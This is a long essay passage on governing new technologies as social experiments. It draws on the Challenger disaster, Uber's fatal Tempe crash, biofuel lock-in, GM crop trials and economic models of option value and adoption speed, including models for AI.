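A society that learns by trial and error has to tolerate some errors, and critics worry that this weakens its judgement. They claim that calling a technology an experiment excuses the injuries it causes, that people who have tolerated a failure several times stop seeing it as a failure, and that a trial makes a technology so hard to remove that the results no longer matter.

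### Whether the word "experiment" excuses injury

A laboratory scientist learns something even from a bad result. If a company talks about its customers' injuries in the same way, it presents the injuries as data and looks like a researcher instead of the cause of the harm. A company that calls a product launch an experiment may also receive the tolerance society shows for laboratory mistakes, even though its own mistakes reach the public.

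The opposite view is that the word "experiment" exposes what was hidden. The European expert group that van de Poel quotes, whose members included Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, thought that modern societies were unavoidably experimental but that this was "usually deleted from public view and public negotiation". Once officials admit that people are subjects in an experiment, they can expect questions about who approved it, who is watching the results and what would lead them to stop it. Few people asked the makers of nano-sunscreen such questions while it was seen as just another cosmetic.

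Calling the use of a technology an experiment can make harm seem normal or help protect people from it, depending on the duties that come with the word. The scientists who released radioactive iodine in Idaho knew that they were running an experiment, but this did not protect the people who drank the milk. In medicine today, experiments require independent review, and participants have a right to leave. The criticism is therefore fair to a company that adopts the word without any duties, but not to van de Poel, who attaches sixteen conditions to it.

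The philosopher Martin Peterson made a different objection in a 2013 paper called "New Technologies Should not be Treated as Social Experiments". He was concerned less with excuses than with a change of subject. Van de Poel summarised the objection in his reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013): his proposal would replace the question "Is technology X ethically acceptable?" with a new one. The argument can be set out like this:

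1. People who argue about a new technology want to know whether it is ethically acceptable.
2. Van de Poel asks whether it is acceptable to experiment with it.
3. An answer to his question does not answer theirs.
4. His proposal therefore leaves the original question open.

The third step is sometimes right. Suppose a city wants to try cameras that identify every passer-by. It could start with one street, monitor the effects and make the cameras easy to take down. Someone who thinks governments should never track innocent people would still object, and no result of the trial could answer that objection.

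But when the disagreement is about effects that nobody knows yet, setting the original question aside does not mean giving up an answer, because nobody can answer it yet. A regulator in 1950 could not have known whether CFCs were acceptable, but it could have decided whether to allow them in a few products while somebody looked for problems. Van de Poel's framework also leaves room for objections on principle, because a democratically legitimate body has to approve the experiment and may refuse.

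In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, Peterson (2017) returned to the dispute and criticised three possible motivations for van de Poel's view. In its summary of a chapter from Peterson's textbook, Oxford University Press compares the experimental approach with the formal technology assessment practised in the United States from 1972 to 1995, and notes that nobody has formally tested the experimental approach in an institution. So there is no record of whether officials who think of new technologies as experiments become more careful or more lenient.

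### How people get used to failure

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings in a joint failed to seal it. Engineers had first found damage to a ring of this kind after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981. Under the original design, the gas should not have damaged the rings. The engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still work, and accepted the damage. Later flights caused worse damage, and they found reasons to accept that too. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the rings might not seal in very cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

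In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed with the many people who had concluded that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She found that people had mostly followed NASA's rules, recorded the damage and discussed it. She called what happened the "normalization of deviance". The departure from the original standard became normal because people took each decision as the starting point for the next.

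A gradual trial is vulnerable to this because it consists of many such decisions. Suppose a regulator lets a trial continue as long as injuries rise by no more than 20 percent a year. If there are 10 injuries in the first year, there can be 12 in the second and about 21 in the fifth without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed limit of 12 injuries a year would have ended that trial in the third year.

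Past success can also mislead people. The shuttle had flown 24 times before without losing a crew. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38 percent.

The Challenger disaster is awkward for anyone who expects monitoring to stop harm from seeming normal. NASA recovered used boosters and inspected the O-rings, so it had evidence of the damage. But it had not decided how much damage would ground the shuttle before anyone had a stake in a particular flight going ahead.

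### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail how the company ran its tests.

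The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicyclist and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second at such moments, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

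The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also counted Herzberg's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs, as a contributing factor.

Uber recorded what the car did in great detail. It also had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Because the checks mostly followed reports, Uber could not tell from them how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash.

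About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A new tablet made it easier to log events, and smaller crews let the company run more cars. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, thought Uber had also made the change because things were going so well that a second person seemed unnecessary. The operator had completed the route 73 times, and people watch a system less carefully when it seldom fails, a tendency the NTSB calls "automation complacency".

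Automation complacency resembles what Vaughan described but isn't quite the same. NASA's engineers saw damage and explained it away, whereas people at Uber relaxed because little had gone wrong. The Uber case most resembles Challenger in how the company dealt with jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's training covered them, yet the company kept testing software that could not anticipate them.

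The operators had consented by taking the job, and passengers on Uber's earlier test rides by choosing to get in, but Herzberg had no such choice. Arizona's governor, an elected official, had approved the testing of automated cars in general by executive order in 2015. But the state did not require an application, Uber did not submit one, and no public body in Arizona reviewed Uber's plan for keeping other road users safe. Van de Poel asks for approval of the experiment itself, which is much more than this.

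Uber stopped its road tests everywhere the next day. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, under quite different conditions.

| | At the time of the crash | After tests resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One operator | Two |
| Watching the operator | Recordings, rarely reviewed | Immediate alerts, with a report to a supervisor |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off while the car drove itself | On |
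| Pedestrians outside crosswalks | Software could not anticipate them | Software could |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Safety management | One of the head of operations' duties | A separate department |

Most of these safeguards were available before anybody died. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its standard braking system, which Uber had switched off to avoid interference between radars, would have prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the rest. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research group's track test also suggested that the system could have helped. Uber could have learned that pedestrians jaywalk and that bored people look at their phones without a death on a public road. It therefore failed van de Poel's condition that an experimenter first exhaust other reasonable ways of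 learning, and the lessons it drew from the death would be a poor excuse for it.

The NTSB did not accept the software's experimental status as an excuse either. Its investigators wrote that errors should be expected in any system under development, and concluded that Uber should therefore have had more layers of protection. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company. In its formal finding, however, the board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed the company's failings only as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable, because anyone's vigilance would fade after so many uneventful trips. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but Green's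 criticism seems fair, since Uber had designed a test that depended on one person staying alert.

State governments responded differently to the crash. Pennsylvania published guidance for such tests four months later, and its officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced it. Arizona suspended Uber's tests but, as of November 2019, had not changed its rules, so any other company could still test cars there as Uber had.

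### How a trial can lock in the technology it tests

Even when people recognize a harm, it may have become too expensive to end. In a 1989 article, the economist W. Brian Arthur described one way this happens. Some technologies become more attractive as more people use them, an effect he called increasing returns. Manufacturers learn to make them cheaply, mechanics learn to repair them, and other companies sell things that work with them.

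Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while the other half value them the other way round. Each existing user adds 0.1 to a technology's value, and buyers arrive in random order. Once A leads by more than 20 users, every later buyer chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer B. If a trial gave A 30 users before B had any, the market would be committed to A before anybody knew which technology was safer.

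Investment has a similar effect. The owners of a factory expect income from it and will fight to keep it open, although in theory money already spent should not influence a decision to stop, because it is gone either way. Users also come to depend on the technology, as when farmers sell the machines they used before.

Suppose ending a harm is worth 10, and the cost of removing the technology is 1 at launch and doubles each year.

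| Years since launch | Cost of removal | Net gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | −6 |

After four years, stopping is no longer worthwhile, so any legal right to stop that the regulator has kept is of no practical use. A regulator that asked in year three for one more year of evidence would lose its last chance to gain from stopping. Even if the harm were ten times as bad, so that ending it would gain 100, stopping would be worthwhile for only three more years, because removal would cost 128 in year seven.

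The example assumes that the harm stays the same size while the cost of removal grows. If both double every year, stopping is as worthwhile in year four as it was at launch. Lock-in therefore requires people's dependence on the technology to grow faster than the harm, perhaps because the alternatives disappear. A growing number of users is not enough by itself. If the developer limits growth so that the cost of removal rises by only 1 a year, stopping is still worthwhile in year eight.

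Resistance to stricter rules on European biofuels grew with investment in them. Asveld (2016), in *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, describes how the European Union required each member state to get 10 percent of its transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. Most relied on fuels made from edible crops. Evidence then mounted that when farmers grow fuel instead of food, others clear land elsewhere to grow the food. This clearing can release so much carbon dioxide that the fuel harms the climate more than oil does. The European Commission proposed capping these fuels at 5 percent. Biofuel companies and several member states objected, and an industry representative said that stricter rules would be unfair to those who had already invested. The Commission raised the cap to 7 percent and left the emissions from land clearing out of its calculations.

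Asveld thinks an experimental approach might have avoided this, and she has a point. The EU created a market through laws and subsidies instead of running a trial, even though critics had suspected the problem with land early on. So the case is better evidence against introducing a technology quickly on a large scale than against testing it on a small one. But it does show how quickly a technology gains defenders, and a trial large enough to need its own factories would gain them too.

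### Whether crop trials test a crop or prepare its approval

Some opponents of a technology object to the trial itself because they believe the decision has already been made. This happened with genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. In "GM crops on trial" (2007), Les Levidow and Susan Carr analysed the development of these crops as a real-world experiment. EU law required developers to release them in steps, from small plots towards general sale. Supporters could see each step as a test the crop might fail, while opponents could see it as a stage on the way to market.

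In 1999 the British government began farm-scale trials of maize, beet and oilseed rape that had been genetically modified (GM) to survive particular weedkillers. Companies agreed not to grow the crops commercially until the trials were over. Scientists divided each field in two, planted one half with a GM crop and the other with an ordinary one, and counted the weeds and insects in each half. Many environmentalists objected that the trials examined only how the weedkillers affected wildlife. They also objected that pollen could spread from the fields before the public had decided whether it wanted the crops, and some of them pulled up the plants.

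The results, published in 2003, partly supported both sides. GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the ordinary crops, and the government opposed growing them, so approval had not been decided in advance. GM maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize, but farmers had sprayed much of the ordinary maize with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. The government was willing to accept the GM maize under certain conditions, and the company behind it gave up the plan within weeks.

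The trials were a real test of the question the scientists asked, but they could not settle whether Britain should have GM crops at all, which was what many protesters cared about. Peterson's objection therefore applies here. One way to tell a test from a preparation for approval is to ask beforehand which result would keep the product off the market and who would have to act on it.

### What would make a stopping rule credible

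Van de Poel requires the people running an experiment to be able and willing to stop it. Nearly everyone is willing at the start, when they would lose little by stopping and nothing has gone wrong. His other conditions help answer each part of the charge but leave some practical questions open.

| Worry | Conditions that help | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| The word "experiment" excuses injury | Exhaust other ways of learning; make responsibilities clear; inform the subjects; compensate for irreversible harm | Who decides whether the experimenter has done this? |
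| People get used to failure | Monitor; be willing to stop; let subjects influence the experiment | Which result requires a stop? |
| The trial becomes too costly to end | Scale up deliberately; avoid lock-in; keep harm reversible | Who pays for withdrawal? |

The person who decides whether an experiment continues should not gain from continuing it. Large medical trials often have a committee of independent doctors and statisticians who see the results as they come in and can recommend an early end. The NTSB wanted a similar check at the start of road tests, in which a group of experts would examine each company's plan before Arizona gave it a permit. Pennsylvania's experience suggests that such reviews find gaps. Officials there asked all six applicants for more information before approving any of them. But it is not enough for the decision-maker to belong to another organisation. NASA was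 supposed to supervise the company that made Challenger's boosters, yet NASA officials wanted to launch and disputed the engineers' warning.

Criteria set in advance keep people from judging each failure by the last one, but they are hard to write. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in roughly the 18 months before Herzberg's death. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them. A rule that ended the trial after any collision would have stopped it early for reasons that had little to do with the software, so most triggers should probably lead to a pause and a review. Companies may also adapt to what the regulator counts. California requires them to report how often their systems hand back control, and critics told the state that this could tempt a company to let its software keep driving when it should hand back control.

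No one can write a criterion for a harm that nobody has imagined, but a regulator can require a halt whenever monitoring breaks down. If Arizona had suspended tests by any company that failed to review a set share of its operators' recordings each week, Uber would have had to review that share or stop testing, and no one would have needed to foresee this particular crash.

Money for withdrawal matters because the company that pays for removal may not gain from it. In year three of the worked example, stopping would bring society a net gain of 2, but a company that had to pay the removal cost of 8 would resist, or might go bankrupt and leave others to pay. Before American coal companies can get a permit to mine land, they must post a bond to cover the cost of restoring it. A developer could likewise deposit the estimated cost of removal and add to the deposit as its technology spread.

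The deposit would not make removal cheaper for society, so stopping in year four would still cost more than it was worth. But the developer would have had to deposit 8 by year three and 16 by year four, which would give it a reason to grow more slowly or to build something easier to remove.

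## How the source of knowledge decides between waiting and trying

A regulator who can reliably stop a trial may still not know whether to start it, because research might answer the same question without exposing anyone. Economists have modeled how the choice between waiting and trying depends largely on where the knowledge would come from and whether early harm can be kept small.

### Option value

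In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it as wilderness. Leaving the land wild keeps both choices open, because a developer can still build on it next year, while building on it destroys the wilderness permanently. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, keeping the choice open has a value, called option value. Economists often call it "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. The economist Claude Henry published the same idea as Arrow and Fisher, also in 1974.

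Delay has this value only if someone learns something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher had in mind information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That is reasonable for a forest, which biologists can study without cutting it down, but less so for a new technology, because some of its effects appear only when people use it.

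### A worked example

Suppose society can use a technology for two periods. With probability 0.8 it is safe, and full use yields a benefit of 10 per period. Otherwise it is harmful, and full use causes an irreversible loss of 100. A trial at one-tenth scale brings one-tenth of the benefit or loss and reveals, before the second period, whether the technology is safe. Suppose at first that research would also reveal this by then.

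- Full use now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4.
- Waiting for the research is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because society gives up the first period's benefit and then uses the technology only if it is safe.
- A contained trial is worth 0.8 × (1 + 10) − 0.2 × 10 = 6.8.

Waiting is the best choice here. Society learns nothing from the trial that it would not have learned from the research, so the trial's value is a weighted average of one-tenth full use and nine-tenths waiting (0.1 × −4 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.8). An average cannot be higher than both of the values it combines, so if research is certain to settle the question in time, a trial is never better than both full use and waiting, whatever the chance of harm.

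Now suppose that only use reveals the truth, so the regulator learns nothing by waiting. Full use in the second period would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the regulator would keep the restriction, and waiting is worth 0. The trial is still worth 6.8 and is now the best choice. Wildavsky had this situation in mind when he argued that people discover safety through small mistakes.

The trial is attractive only because its small scale limits the harm it can do. If even a trial could cause the whole loss, as the release of an organism that spreads by itself might, it would be worth 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 100 = −11.2. That is worse than full use, because society would run the same risk for a smaller benefit. Permanent restraint, worth 0, would then be best unless research could reveal the truth after all.

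Finally, suppose the harm is only 20 per period and stops when people stop using the technology. Full use now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12, because if the technology is harmful, society suffers for one period and then gives it up. A trial is worth 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.

| Situation | Full use now | Waiting | Trial | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reveals the truth | −4 | 8 | 6.8 | Wait |
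| Only use reveals the truth | −4 | 0 | 6.8 | Trial |
| Only use reveals the truth, and a trial risks the whole loss | −4 | 0 | −11.2 | Permanent restraint |
| Only use reveals the truth, and the harm is small and stops with use | 12 | 4 | 8.4 | Full use now |

In the last row, waiting is worth 4 because the technology would be worth using in the second period even without new evidence (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If research revealed the truth, waiting would be worth 8, still less than the 12 from trying.

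Option value can also reverse a decision to go ahead. If the probability of safety were 0.9 instead of 0.8, full use now would be worth 18 − 10 = 8. A regulator who thought the choice was between now and never would approve the technology. But waiting for research would be worth 9, so the regulator should wait.

These results assume that research always succeeds. If it might not settle the question in time, waiting is worth 8 multiplied by the probability that it does. Waiting then beats the trial only if that probability is above 85 percent (6.8 divided by 8), which is high for research into a young technology.

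The possibility of a small trial also complicates the theory. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need to be modified when people can develop land to any degree, rather than all or not at all. This matters for technologies partly because partial use can provide information.

### When expecting to learn justifies restraint now

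Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that the prospect of better science can be a reason to go ahead rather than hold back. They studied a good whose consumption may cause future damage, while scientists gradually learn how severe that damage will be.

Suppose a household burns a fuel whose fumes may build up indoors to harmful levels. Ten loads over two winters would be safe in any case, and more would be safe if the fuel were harmless. If the household will never learn whether the fuel is harmless, it might burn five loads each winter. If it expects to find out after the first winter, it might burn six or seven loads that winter, since it probably won't have to cut back later. If the fuel proves harmful, the household can still stay within the limit by burning only three or four loads the next winter.

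The household can make up for early use by using less later. This was impossible in the two-period example, where a society that had suffered the loss of 100 could do nothing about it afterwards.

But better information also makes future consumption more variable, since people will cut back sharply after bad news and consume freely after good news. People who dislike this variability have a reason to hold back now. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if this motive is strong enough compared with people's general dislike of risk.

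The exact condition is that absolute prudence is at least twice absolute risk aversion. Let u(c) be the satisfaction that someone gets from consumption c, with primes denoting derivatives. Absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′ and measures how much people dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence is −u‴/u″ and measures how much more they save when the future becomes less certain.

Economists often use a formula for satisfaction in which risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, where a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. With this formula, prudence is at least twice risk aversion, as the condition requires, only if γ is no more than 1. If γ is 0.5, prudence is 1.5/c and twice risk aversion is 1/c, so expected progress favours restraint. If γ is 2, prudence is 3/c and twice risk aversion is 4/c, so expected progress favours using more now. Economists often choose values above 1. People who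 dislike risk more may therefore have less reason to hold back while they wait for science, the opposite of what most supporters of precaution would expect.

Irreversibility is a separate reason for restraint, because people cannot correct early use later. But Gollier and Treich, writing without Jullien, concluded that the general advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" because of the other effects. A regulator who justifies a restriction by pointing to future research therefore needs to explain why people could not make up for early use afterwards. A regulator could easily have done this for asbestos, because inhaling a fibre cannot be undone.

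### Knowledge that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that promises faster growth in every sector but might turn out to have disastrous uses. They had generative AI in mind, though the model would fit other technologies. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. They call this irreversibility, but it is closer to lock-in.

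As long as no disaster occurs, society becomes more confident that none will. In one numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Full adoption takes about 40 years if output grows by 2.6 percent a year with the new technology and 2 percent with the old one.

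If the new technology makes output grow by 3.8 percent instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, so the damage grows faster too. With a discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71 (1 divided by 0.014). At 3.8 percent growth, the present value is 500 (1 divided by 0.002). Most of the benefit also lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it. The result applies when the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

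The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, because they are very sensitive to the gap between the growth rate and the discount rate, as the jump from 71 to 500 shows. The example also assumes that the old and new technologies start out equally productive, so at first there is almost nothing to gain from switching. Partly for that reason, even the least dangerous sector should wait about 18 years in the slower-growing case, according to the model's formula.

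The model's most important assumption here is that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors, but they leave this question to later work.

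### Knowledge that comes from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its main model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals adoption as a share of full adoption. Society is certain to discover the harm at full adoption, has a 10 percent chance at one-tenth adoption, and learns nothing if nobody uses the technology.

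Learning from use can justify adopting a technology even when its expected harm at first exceeds its benefit. Suppose that in each of two periods, full use brings a benefit of 10 and a harmful technology also does damage of 40, and that people can stop using it at any time. If the chance of harm is 35 percent, the first period is worth 10 − 0.35 × 40 = −4, so a regulator who could not learn would refuse. But after one period of full use, society will know whether the technology is safe and will continue only if it is, which makes the second period worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5. The total is 2.5, so the regulator should accept the expected loss in the first period because of what it will learn.

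Gans compared this with what he calls "lab learning", in which society can discover harm without adopting the technology, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how the possibility of learning changes first-period adoption. An optimistic regulator is one who would adopt the technology even without a chance to learn.

| Source of knowledge | If people can stop using the technology | If they cannot |
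|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may try a little |
| Research | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from this difference in assumptions. Each can be right about different technologies. Gans thinks laboratory methods work when laboratory conditions resemble those in use, as they often do for drugs and building materials. They work less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change people's behaviour once everyone uses it.

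But his assumption weakens the case for small trials. In the two-period example, a trial at one-tenth scale was certain to reveal the truth. If it had only a 10 percent chance of revealing any harm, a trial that revealed none would reduce the probability of harm only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. Full use would still be a bad bet, so the regulator would stop after the trial, having lost 1.2 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10) and learned almost nothing.

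If the trial misses a harm, full use follows and causes the loss of 100. The trial is therefore worth 6.8 − 0.2 × 100 × the chance of missing a harm, which is positive only if that chance is below 34 percent. This means the trial needs at least about a two-in-three chance of detecting a harm that exists. A trial of a drug that injures one patient in ten would easily meet this requirement. A trial of a biofuel on a few farms would not reveal that worldwide demand for it leads to forest clearing, because a few farms do not change the price of food.

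### Knowledge from both sources

Real technologies usually reveal some of their effects through use and others only with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model and includes effects that become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. Asbestos is an example, since neither a large one-year trial nor a thirty-year study without exposed workers would have revealed how many people it would kill.

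In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success, or suffers less from harm, than society does. They conclude that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the firm can expand in each period. The cap changes as public evidence arrives. Of the policies they consider, this one gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the firm has learned privately.

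This is because the firm is keener on the technology than society is. If the firm goes more slowly than the limit allows, perhaps because of bad news only it has received, society would want it to slow down too. The regulator therefore only needs to stop the firm from going too fast. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the limit later, which matters because a firm may not take a rule seriously if it expects the regulator to give in.

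Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should decide. Their result also assumes that the regulator can enforce it.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives over time without using any resources. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) instead assumes that an AI developer builds up knowledge by using computing power for safety research. The developer must take that computing power from either serving its customers or developing better models. If nobody does the research, waiting in the two-period example is worth 0 instead of 8.

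### How strong the evidence must be

The models so far deal with whether to wait for evidence. A regulator must also decide what to do with the evidence it has, which is usually weak. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) approaches this decision with signal detection theory, a method for deciding when a noisy signal is strong enough to act on.

The rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Restricting is better if the probability of harm, given the evidence, multiplied by the cost of a missed hazard, exceeds the probability of safety multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' rule turns this into a test of the evidence itself. Let the evidence ratio be how likely the evidence would be if the technology were harmful, divided by how likely it would be if the technology were safe. The regulator should restrict when

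evidence ratio > [P(safe) / P(harmful)] × [cost of false alarm / cost of missed hazard].

Suppose that 10 percent of new technologies are harmful and that a missed hazard is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The right-hand side is then 9 × 1/100 = 0.09. If the evidence is five times as likely to come from a safe technology as from a harmful one, the evidence ratio is 0.2, which is above 0.09, so the regulator should still restrict the technology. The chance of harm is only about 2 percent, but the expected loss from a missed hazard is still about twice the loss from a false alarm.

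How often this leads to mistakes depends on how well the tests separate safe technologies from harmful ones. Signal detection theory measures this separation by d′, the distance between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group. The scores overlap heavily at d′ = 1 and much less at d′ = 3. The table applies the rule to 1,000 technologies, 100 of them harmful, assuming that scores in each group follow a bell curve. It counts a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a missed hazard as a loss of 100.

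| Policy | Safe technologies restricted | Harmful technologies permitted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Restrict everything | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Follow weak evidence (d′ = 1) | 875 | 0.2 | 893 |
| Follow stronger evidence (d′ = 3) | 218 | 1.1 | 325 |

With weak evidence, the regulator restricts about 97 percent of safe technologies, and the tests are hardly worth running. With stronger evidence, it restricts about 24 percent of them. It also allows slightly more of the harmful ones, because it now has reason to trust a good result.

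This gives a regulator a strong reason to improve the tests. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 because society forgoes 20 years of benefits, and a year of research would raise d′ from 1 to 3. Restricting everything for that year would cause a loss of 900/20 = 45, and later mistakes would add about 314, bringing the total to roughly 360. Deciding at once on weak evidence would cause a loss of 893. The provisional restriction is much better, as long as the research produces better tests. If the tests can improve only when people use the technology, a year's restriction would add to the loss and leave d′ at 1.

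The decision also depends on how costly each error is. If a missed hazard were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side would be 9 × 1/2 = 4.5, and the regulator would permit a technology unless the evidence pointed fairly strongly to harm. Kaivanto argues that moderate versions of the precautionary principle and the innovation principle are therefore compatible. The regulator should restrict a technology without waiting for proof if a missed hazard has a much greater expected cost than a false alarm, and permit it if the reverse is true. When the expected costs are closer, it should wait and monitor, and Kaivanto includes regulatory sandboxes in this category.

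Arguing about the two principles this way seems better than treating them as rival philosophies, because it directs attention to the size of the losses. It will not end the argument, because people disagree about those losses. When the evidence is very weak, that disagreement determines what they decide. If d′ were 0, the tests would be useless, and someone whose right-hand side was just below 1 would restrict every technology, while someone whose right-hand side was just above 1 would permit them all.

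### What the models assume away

Somebody has to supply the probabilities for each of these calculations, and experts may disagree about them too much for the calculations to settle anything. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, mentions a survey of experts and forecasters on the worst risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates differed by a factor of about 100. In the two-period example, lowering the chance of harm by a factor of 100, from 20 percent to 0.2 percent, raises the value of full use now from −4 to almost 20.

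A regulator can also easily misjudge how much a quiet period proves, because that depends on how long a disaster would take to arrive. Acemoglu and Lensman assume an average of 20 years, so 20 quiet years reduce the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 8 percent. If the average were 100 years, the same quiet period would reduce the chance only to 17 percent. A regulator who does not know what kind of disaster to expect can hardly know which average to use.

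Economists have ways of dealing with missing probabilities. Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle* lists ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, among the effects that may support precaution. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit works even if the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned. But their model still starts with a probability that the technology is good or bad and an account of how public evidence about it will arrive.

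Under ignorance, the list of outcomes is incomplete as well. In the two-period example, research reveals only whether the technology causes the harm the regulator has listed, so the same calculation for CFCs in 1950 would have ended in approval. A regulator can add an entry for harms nobody has thought of, but it has to guess how likely they are, how much damage they might do and whether a trial would reveal them.

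## Staged release, adaptive management and regulatory sandboxes

A regulator who has no reliable probabilities can still control how fast a technology spreads. Regulators of crops, drugs, fish farms and financial products often let a new technology advance in stages, each of which depends on evidence from the one before. Some writers think precaution, properly understood, has always meant something like this.

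### Latour's claim that precaution means experiment

The French sociologist Bruno Latour (2001), in *¿Qué protocolo requieren los nuevos experimentos colectivos?*, argued that people have misread the precautionary principle as a rule of abstention. He blamed an old picture of rational action in which experts first agree on the facts and officials then apply them, so officials do nothing while experts disagree. He countered that nobody puts off marriage until all the risks have gone, and that in daily life people take more care when they take bigger risks. He concluded that the principle calls for experiment, invention and risk-taking, done with care. Olivier Godard also denied that the principle is or could be a rule of abstention.

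Waiting for certainty is different from being careful. In the French contaminated blood affair of the 1980s, waiting meant continuing to supply blood products that were giving patients HIV. Defenders of the ministers responsible said that nobody had full knowledge at the time. Latour (1999), in *Ecological and Sanitary*, found this defence "terrifying" because it implied that officials need not act until the science is complete.

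However, the comparison with marriage is incomplete, because a couple choose their own risk, whereas collective experiments expose people who never agreed to take part. Latour accepts this and asks for informed consent, but that brings back van de Poel's problem that one person could veto an experiment affecting millions. Some experiments also cannot be undone. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2014) summarised guidelines from the International Union for Conservation of Nature, under which a ban may be necessary if the damage is likely to be irreversible or the species or ecosystem is particularly vulnerable. In those cases precaution does mean abstaining, and calling it an experiment hides that somebody has to give something up.

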